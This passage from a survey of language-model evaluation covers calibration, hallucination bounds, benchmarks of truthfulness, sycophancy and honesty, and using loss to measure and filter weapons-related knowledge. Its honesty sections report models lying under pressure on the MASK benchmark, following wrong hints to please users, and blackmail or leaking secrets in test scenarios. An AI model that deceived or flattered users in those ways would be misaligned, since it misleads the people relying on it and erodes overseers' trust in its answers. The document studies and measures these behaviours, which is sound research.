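For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, many increases in confidence require more than 5 to 10 percentage points of extra accuracy to keep perplexity from rising. As confidence approaches 1, so does the required accuracy. However, a model that is accurate but unsure can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident, even as it makes more mistakes. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.551, while one that is right only 77% of the time at 0.80 has a loss of 0.542.

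Real models are more confident in some answers than in others, and Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single confidence value that fits both a real model's loss and its accuracy. The curves show that selecting by perplexity can favor the less accurate model, but not how often this happens.

The paper also proves a result about long inputs, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof relies on a 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues, which applies to transformers with most of the common ways of encoding token order. According to the theorem, if two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions, the model gives nearly the same probabilities after both. If we flip one bit in a long string that the model copies confidently, the model's predictions hardly change, so it writes out the original string and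 gets the flipped bit wrong. That one error barely changes the average loss because the string is long.

The proof assumes that the model can copy the original string correctly at any length, that it always outputs its most probable token, and that no probability falls below some fixed minimum. It shows that the model must get some string wrong, but not that such strings are common. How long they have to be depends on the model. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They agree that this result comes mainly from averaging over many tokens and has little to do with the logarithm.

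Their last experiment is more relevant to choosing a test corpus. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so the loss ranked the checkpoints well. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst losses because it gave high probability to its wrong answers. This is one toy task, and an unusually hard one for transformers, but the result suggests extra caution when test texts differ greatly from the training data.

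### Tokens, whole answers and stated confidence

A model can be well calibrated on its next token without being calibrated in what it tells a user. Next-token calibration is the easiest kind to check, and it is most informative for multiple-choice questions, where one token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. Base models are usually well calibrated on these questions.

Token probabilities are less informative when a model answers in sentences. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A probability of 0.4 for "The" as the first word reflects uncertainty about phrasing, not about which city is the capital. As an extreme case, Kalai and Vempala cite old models that predicted each word from only the previous two and were well calibrated on tokens but wrote mostly gibberish.

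Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration on the meaning of answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, often using another language model. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. If 35 of the 50 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

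One study ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were not better calibrated than less accurate ones. If one base model has a lower loss than another, that is therefore only weak evidence that its answers are better calibrated.

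Nakkiran and colleagues explain this result with the properties of log loss. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They also assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but not fully proved. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

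That condition often fails when a model reasons before it answers. On mathematics problems, base models that wrote out a chain of thought were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. So good calibration on short answers doesn't carry over when the same model reasons at length.

Stated confidence is the probability a model writes down, as in "I'm 90% sure". Held-out loss doesn't measure this, because it depends on how likely the model is to write those words, which can be any probability. There is less evidence on stated confidence, but it points towards overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was often too high, possibly because models imitate how people express uncertainty. *Calibration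 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that fine-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. Evaluators should therefore keep the question format fixed.

### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report, which found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

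Later work found the same in other models and for whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers was much worse calibrated. This fits their theory, since fine-tuning on examples still minimizes log loss and training on pairs doesn't.

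*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. It reports the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Post-training raised the ECE from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B, an average gap of about 26 percentage points in each. The base models mostly gave low probabilities to their wrong answers, so they made only 38 to 104 errors with high confidence.

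The rewards used in training seem to be one cause of overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites work showing that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also blame benchmarks. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model always does at least as well by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

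### Why a calibrated base model can still assert falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala argue that base models will state some falsehoods because they are calibrated. They consider a model that is trained on error-free documents with at most one fact each, and then writes documents without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, like who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, so the model can't infer them from other facts. False statements of this kind far outnumber true ones, and the training data gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another.

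Suppose there are a million training documents, and 200,000 of them each state a fact that appears in no other document. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new documents will state a fact that isn't in the training data. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would be miscalibrated, because it would give them a combined probability of 100% when their real share is about 80%. A calibrated model has to spread about 20% of its probability over unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the training data doesn't show which ones are true.

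With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;M-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

Here $M$ is the share of the $n$ training documents whose fact appears only once, and falsehoods outnumber facts by at least $e^s$ to one. In the example, if falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a perfectly calibrated model states falsehoods at least 19% of the time.

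Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, where half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. The model counts a response as valid if its probability is above a threshold, which is one divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. Their bound is

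$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{sorting error}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\Delta$$

where $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and wrong responses to prompt $c$. $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's own responses and the training responses in how often their probability is above the threshold. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, its error rate when it writes answers is at least 19.5%, minus $\Delta$. Pretraining should make $\Delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together.

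Kalai and Vempala's argument covers fewer kinds of falsehood than the title of their 2023 paper might suggest. They see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times in its training data. They count the titles of published articles among these facts, so invented references need another explanation, such as limited model capacity. Better prediction also doesn't always bring more falsehoods. A model that perfectly matched an error-free text distribution would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training data.

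*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines a fact as anything the distribution of documents can contain, so it has no notion of truth apart from the text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this by separating valid responses from errors directly, though it still assumes the training data is free of errors.

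The bound also applies only to calibrated models, and developers can give up this kind of calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that often replies "I don't know" departs from its training text, where that reply is rare, so it may be miscalibrated in the bound's sense. It can still be well calibrated in its stated confidence and in its choice of when to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper on the same theory, concludes that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated in the bound's sense. This conclusion does not justify the overconfidence reported in *The Alignment Paradox*, where models gave near-certain probabilities to false answers.

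Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item in a film's record from the item before. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. In fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made calibration worse but cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. This supports the predicted trade-off, at least in small experiments. The strength of the relationship varied so much between models that they advise against using the bound to calculate a hallucination rate.

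### What to measure besides loss

An evaluator can check next-token calibration in the same run that produces the loss. At each position, they record the most probable token, its probability and whether it was the actual next token. They then group the predictions by probability and compare each group's average probability with how often its predictions were correct. The method of Nakkiran and colleagues checks calibration on whole answers. It works on any model the evaluator can sample from, but it takes many samples per question. If the base model is available, testing it too will show how much post-training changed calibration. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of the post-trained one.

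The ECE should appear next to accuracy and the separation part of the loss, since the forecaster who gives 30% every day has an ECE of zero. Measuring it reliably also takes many questions. With 1,000 questions in ten equal groups, an accuracy near 80% in one group has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a 5-point gap in that group could easily be chance.

To test stated confidence, an evaluator can ask the model for a probability with each answer and compute the log loss on those probabilities. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes this loss infinite, so the evaluator has to set a maximum probability, such as 99.9%, before the test.

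Another useful check is whether a model acts on its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling it to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. For a threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* used a version of this test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The questions came from SimpleQA, whose creators picked them to be hard for earlier models, so the four models tested may be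 less overconfident on ordinary questions.

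## Checking truthfulness and honesty

A model is truthful to the degree that what it says is true, and honest to the degree that it says what it represents as true. Suppose one model has learned from its training text that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and it says so to everyone, including a user who plainly hopes to hear the opposite. It is being honest, even though the claim is false. A second model correctly answers a neutral question by saying that nobody can see the wall from the Moon, but when a travel company instructs it to promote tours, it lies and tells customers that they could. A test made up of neutral questions would score the second model higher despite its dishonesty.

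*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for Dutch government use, defines honesty differently. It counts a model as honest if it admits its limitations instead of making up an answer, which is closer to calibration.

### Why a good predictor repeats misconceptions

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of the sentences that answer a certain question repeat a misconception and 30% give the right answer. The best predictor gives the falsehood a probability of 0.7 and has an average loss of 0.611 nats on the answer. A model that gives the falsehood a probability of only 0.05 has an average loss of 2.112 nats. Calibration can also force a base model to invent facts, but that is a different problem, because here the falsehood is in the training text.

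Real text also contains clues about who wrote it. Suppose three quarters of those sentences come from forums, where 90% repeat the misconception, and the rest come from reference works, where 10% do. The overall share that repeat it is still 70%. A model that can distinguish the two sources gives the falsehood a probability of 0.9 on forums and 0.1 in reference works, and its average loss falls to 0.325. But someone who writes to it in the style of a forum post is now more likely to get the falsehood.

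It also matters whether people make the same mistake. If 30% of writers give the right answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over 20 different errors, each error gets only 3.5%, so a model that outputs its most probable answer will be right. If the 70% all make the same mistake, the model will repeat it.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training adds any preference for the truth beyond these frequencies. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could produce, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct one exactly 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters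 gave it 59%, and models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave it about 55–57%. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size, except when the rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. When the false rule appeared in 80% of the solutions, the models preferred it in 90% of pairs.

Popular misconceptions are more like a consistent false rule than random errors, so this result suggests that pretraining alone won't filter them out. The models were small and trained on artificial problems, though, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

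### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of imitated falsehoods, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This is what Lin and colleagues expected to see if models learn false answers from their training text, and they thought that fine-tuning with a training objective other than imitation was more promising than making models larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that began in 2022, collected other tasks on which larger models did worse.

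Later models reversed the trend on TruthfulQA. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that general capability and scores on a multiple-choice version of the test had a rank correlation of 0.81 among chat models and 0.70 among base models.

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) studied 63 base models from 16 families and found that in most families, TruthfulQA scores fell with size among small models and rose with size among large ones. Across the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, loss fell smoothly with no sign of this turn. The size at which the turn happens is much less certain than its existence. Amin's estimate for Pythia is 3.5 billion parameters, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, whose upper end exceeds the largest model in the family. Other families turned anywhere between 0.12 and 7 billion, and a few had no falling phase.

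The reversal has several possible explanations. Stronger models may be better at identifying trick questions and giving the answer a reference work would give. Post-training also rewards correct answers, but it can't fully explain the reversal because base models improved too. Newer models may also have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021.

TruthfulQA is now largely a test of knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped TruthfulQA with exams such as MMLU. For predicting which questions in this group a model would get right, a single ability score per model worked almost as well as a separate score for each benchmark.

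### Which safety scores rise with capability

*Safetywashing* takes its title from the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. To find out which safety benchmarks invite this, Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and took the first principal component, which is the weighted combination along which the models differ most. It captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. These are some of their results for chat models:

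| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing what is ethical (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Coping with distorted text (AdvGLUE) | 0.66 |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
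| Ethical conduct in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's views (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top three safety benchmarks are at least as close to general capability as capability benchmarks typically are to one another. The correlations with training compute were similar for most tests. Ren and colleagues note that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

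They also found that the choice of metric can determine the result. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. Like log loss, the Brier score combines calibration with separation, so comparing models by log loss on such questions will probably also show mostly which model is more accurate.

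The correlations in the middle of the table are weak evidence of a relationship. With 26 models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in 20, and models from the same family are not independent. The results for bias and for two of the three jailbreak methods are therefore compatible with no relationship.

Later work by Desai and colleagues supports the main finding. They also found that ethics benchmarks were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, and their main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024. But they found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common bias test, was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores.

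Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much such correlations depend on the choice of models. They measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation with capability was −0.44 over 21 models and −0.16 over 40. In another test, where models had to recognize harmless behavior by AI agents, the correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20. One correlation from a few dozen models shouldn't settle whether a safety property improves with capability.

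### Sycophancy does not follow one trend

Early evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want, resembled the early TruthfulQA results. In 2022 Perez and others found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and *Safetywashing* found the same pattern in base and chat models. Desai and colleagues later reported that a group of benchmarks including a sycophancy test from the 2022 study had a strong negative correlation with capability. The group also includes the WMDP test of weapons knowledge, so this result only partly confirms the earlier findings.

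More recent studies disagree because they test different things. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked models questions with right answers, either alone or with a correct or incorrect opinion from the user. An incorrect opinion lowered every model's accuracy, but larger models abandoned correct answers less often. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) put false but authoritative-looking material into legal questions and found that larger models were more influenced by it. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed the answers. The largest model's answers changed least, but the effect varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

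One experiment suggests a reason for the disagreement. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint. GPT-5.1 followed the hint on 8 of 100 problems, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 followed it on none. But on easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24–32% of the time. The researchers think GPT-3.5 couldn't construct an argument for the wrong answer on the hard problems. Capability can therefore help a model keep to a right answer, but it can also help the model work out what a user wants to hear and justify it. Which effect is larger depends on the questions and on post-training.

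### Measuring lies directly

To show that a model is lying, an evaluator needs to know what it represents as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer this from the answers a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works in four steps:

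1. The evaluator gives the model a pressure prompt, such as instructions to write a press statement, in which a false claim would serve the purpose better than the truth.
2. The evaluator asks about the same proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check whether the answers are consistent.
3. Another language model converts each reply into a definite claim about the proposition, or marks it as evasive.
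4. A program compares the claims. If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer, the model has lied. If the neutral answer is false, the model is inaccurate but has not necessarily lied.

If a model answers neutral prompts inconsistently, MASK classifies it as having no belief and does not count its false statement as a lie. The automated labels agreed with human ones in 86% of a sample of 150. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies agreed with their labels 84% of the time.

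Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), where honesty is the share of examples without a lie.

This doesn't mean that larger models are more inclined to lie. A small model often has no consistent belief to contradict, so by this definition it can't lie. The published results for five Llama 3 models show the problem. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

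| Model | Accuracy | Honest replies | Lies | Lies as a share of honest replies and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0% | 21.8% | 23.5% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 18.8% | 23.5% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8% | 27.1% | 43.5% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 56% |

The largest model lies more than twice as often as the smallest, but the share of examples that count as either honest or a lie also rises, from 27% to 50%. The last column rises much less. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and compute weakened. The correlation disappeared on a stricter measure, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs. This is stronger evidence that scale does not reliably improve honesty than that it makes models less honest.

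Results from 2026 fit the weaker claim. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used the MASK method and found that neither scale nor general capability guaranteed honesty, and that models of similar size and accuracy could differ greatly in honesty. *DeepSight* (2026) found the opposite of MASK's trend, with models of up to 30 billion parameters and the cheaper "Flash" versions of closed models being less honest on MASK and two similar benchmarks. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b was honest in 88% of cases where the evaluators could identify what it knew, while most of the other models scored around 45%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier models hallucinate less than before, but that researchers have documented incidents of strategic dishonesty.

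MASK assumes an intent to deceive based on how it constructs its prompts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that MASK's labels often disagreed with those of a language model that had read the whole conversation, and that some replies labeled honest seemed to contain lies. The researchers consider these problems less serious for comparing models, as MASK did, than for determining whether a particular reply was a lie.

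### Whether better prediction makes honesty easier

There is a good argument that low loss should help with honesty. Authors differ in what they know, and a model predicts their text better if it can distinguish informed authors from uninformed ones. In the forum and reference-work example, making this distinction reduced the loss from 0.611 to 0.325. A model also predicts a liar's text better if it represents both the truth and what the liar wants others to think. On this view, a strong base model already contains the truth in some form, and developers only have to train the finished model to report it, or build a tool that reads it from the model's internal activity.

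Two papers support parts of this argument. In MASK, larger models' neutral answers were more often consistent. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked three models to argue for false claims and then rate them. On average, the models rated the claims only 5–12% likely to be true but defended them with more confidence than that, so their knowledge was still available while they were deceiving.

Developers can also change a model's honesty without retraining it from scratch. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it generated text and raised its MASK honesty score from 54% to 81%. The gains were smaller on some types of examples, such as invented statistics.

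The most direct evidence on scale comes from *Did you lie?* (2026), which tested four lie detectors on 31 models. The researchers chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used other prompts to make it lie or tell the truth. The detectors worked better on more capable models, but the researchers conclude that such detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes. Some prompts, particularly role-play, may lead a model to temporarily believe the false answer, and its reply is then not a lie by their definition.

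The argument does not cover cases where informed authors are wrong or nobody knows the answer. Training on text prediction rewards a model for representing what careful sources write, which is usually but not always true. Krestnikov's models showed no preference for the truth over most consistent false rules. A tool that reads out what careful sources write would look like a truth detector on trivia but fail on the questions where people most need one.

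None of these studies isolates the effect of loss, because more capable models also differ in size and post-training. A better test would be to take several checkpoints from one pretraining run, give each the same honesty training, and measure how much their lying rates fall on propositions that all of them know. If the rates fell more for the later checkpoints, which have lower loss, then lower loss would have made honesty easier to train, though the developer would still have to do the training.

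### What a loss figure adds to a claim of honesty

MASK tested four models whose pretraining losses 机器之心 listed in a 2026 article on Anthropic's loss curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have equal listed losses and similar accuracy in MASK, at 80% and 82%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave honest replies in 28% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 48%. GPT-4.5 has a lower listed loss than GPT-4o, yet they lied at almost the same rate, 43.5% and 44.5%. Two pairs can't establish a general rule, but if the listed losses are right, the Claude pair shows that models with equal loss can differ in honesty.

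Among models trained on the same data, a lower held-out loss can make it less likely that a model's false statements come from ignorance. But to find out whether the model knows a fact, the evaluator has to ask it neutrally about each proposition in the test.

A developer who claims that a model is honest should report how often it lies under pressure, along with how often it replies honestly, evades the question or has no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B lied at similar rates on the MASK benchmark, 27% and 28%, but Claude gave more than twice as many honest replies. The developer should also run each prompt several times. Over ten runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42% of examples.

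## Checking for dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons. Loss is better for measuring this knowledge than for measuring honesty, because a model that has learned a field's facts predicts text about the field more accurately. For example, an evaluator can measure a model's loss on virology papers to find out how much virology it has learned.

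### What loss on specialist text can show

When a paper names a protein and then describes its function, a model that has learned the fact gives the right words a high probability, while a model that hasn't learned it spreads probability over many alternatives. The same is true of technical terms and the names of standard methods. A low loss over many papers is therefore good evidence that the model knows the field's vocabulary and much of its published content.

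A low loss on text about dangerous subjects doesn't show that the model can use what it knows. A model could predict the wording of a car repair manual well and still be unable to work out why a particular engine won't start. Scientific papers mostly report procedures that worked, so a model can predict them without being good at troubleshooting. The loss also doesn't show whether a finished model would refuse to help.

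Question-based tests come a little closer to practical use. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover facts that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. A high score shows that a model knows such facts, but not that it could carry out a laboratory project.

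A low score on WMDP may only mean that a model is weak, since *Safetywashing* found that WMDP scores correlate closely with general capability. A high loss on specialist text may also only mean that the model is weak, so an evaluator needs to know what loss to expect.

### Comparing with the loss that general ability predicts

Suppose ordinary models have a loss 0.30 nats higher on virology papers than on general text. A model with a general loss of 0.80 should then have a loss of about 1.10 on the papers. If its loss is 1.25, it is 0.15 nats worse than expected, which suggests it lacks some knowledge of virology.

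The weight the 0.15 deserves depends on how much the gap varies among ordinary models. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the model is three standard deviations above the average. If it is 0.10, about one ordinary model in 15 would be at least 0.15 above the average by chance. The gap may also change as models improve, so it is safer to plot specialist loss against general loss for many models and read the expected specialist loss off the fitted line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data can shift such lines a lot, so a developer that uses few scientific papers could produce a model above the line without having filtered anything.

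It also matters which tokens account for the difference. An extra 0.15 nats per token on average could come from 3 extra nats on one token in 20, which would suggest that the model lacks certain terms and facts, or from 0.15 extra nats on every token, which would more likely reflect an unfamiliar style. A normal score is weak evidence of whether the model knows rare details, because they hardly affect the average.

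### Converting the loss into compute

A difference of 0.15 nats is hard to interpret by itself, because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the one before. Several research groups therefore convert the loss into the amount of training that an ordinary model would need to reach it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define a compute ratio for a model $M$ on a set of texts $D$:

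$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}(\ell_{M,D})}{L_D^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base},D})}$$

Here $\ell_{M,D}$ is the model's loss on $D$, and $\ell_{\text{base},D}$ is the final loss of a baseline model trained on all the data. $L_D(s)$ is a curve fitted to the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps, so its inverse gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. If the baseline reached 1.25 at step 30,000 and finished at 1.10 after 100,000 steps, a filtered model with a loss of 1.25 has a compute ratio of 0.30.

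This doesn't mean that the filtered model knows 30% of the field, because much of what it takes to predict text on any subject is ordinary language, which a model can learn elsewhere. In a small experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues left certain topics, such as alien encounters, out of the models' training data. The models still had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on stories about the missing topics. The natural reference point for complete removal is therefore the ratio of a model that never saw the data, not zero.

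### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave the relevant documents out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without such filtering. Their stronger filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biology terms. With the weaker filter, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them.

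O'Brien and colleagues worried that models could do well on WMDP without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other models could all answer nearly a third of the questions from the options alone, so the researchers removed those questions. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. For each option, they computed the average log-probability per token, which is a loss measurement on a very short text, and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer.

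| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options scored separately | MMLU (general exam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filtered models performed at chance when the options were scored separately. With the options shown, they stayed about 10 points above chance, probably in part because they could still rule out implausible answers. The filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the guessable questions that the researchers had removed, so an evaluator who used the full test would have overestimated what these models knew. Separate scoring is less sensitive, though, since even the unfiltered model got only 36%.

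Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models of an unspecified "medium" size. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They measured perplexity only on harmless prose and code, where they found no significant harm, and used questions to test for dangerous knowledge, so their results don't show how much the loss on weapons-related text rose.

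They also tried using loss to find the documents. One candidate classifier compared the perplexity of two models on each document, one of which had been trained on harmful text. If that model's perplexity was much lower than the other's, the document was probably harmful. They ultimately chose an ordinary classifier trained on labeled examples.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report a much larger effect on loss. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some models trained without whole medical documents, and others without individual medical tokens. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical papers with 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching the document-filtered model took about 1/30 of the compute.

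The figure of 7,000 is probably imprecise. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the largest unfiltered model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so the estimate seems to rely on extending the curve below the smallest model. Rathi and Radford add that loss somewhat favors the variant of their method that stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens, so they also tested the largest models in other ways. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop on tests outside biology and medicine. On open-ended health questions, graded by another language model, the models trained without medical tokens were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

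The same experiments show why an evaluator has to test refusals separately. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Both filtered models had lost medical knowledge, but only the one trained with medical tokens removed learned when to refuse. It refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, whereas the model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

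These experiments are easy to interpret when there is a matching model trained on unfiltered data, but outside evaluators usually don't have one. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of its open-weight model, but that companies disclose very little about such filtering. For a model like that, the best available comparison may be with the loss expected from its general ability.

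### Confining knowledge to removable parts

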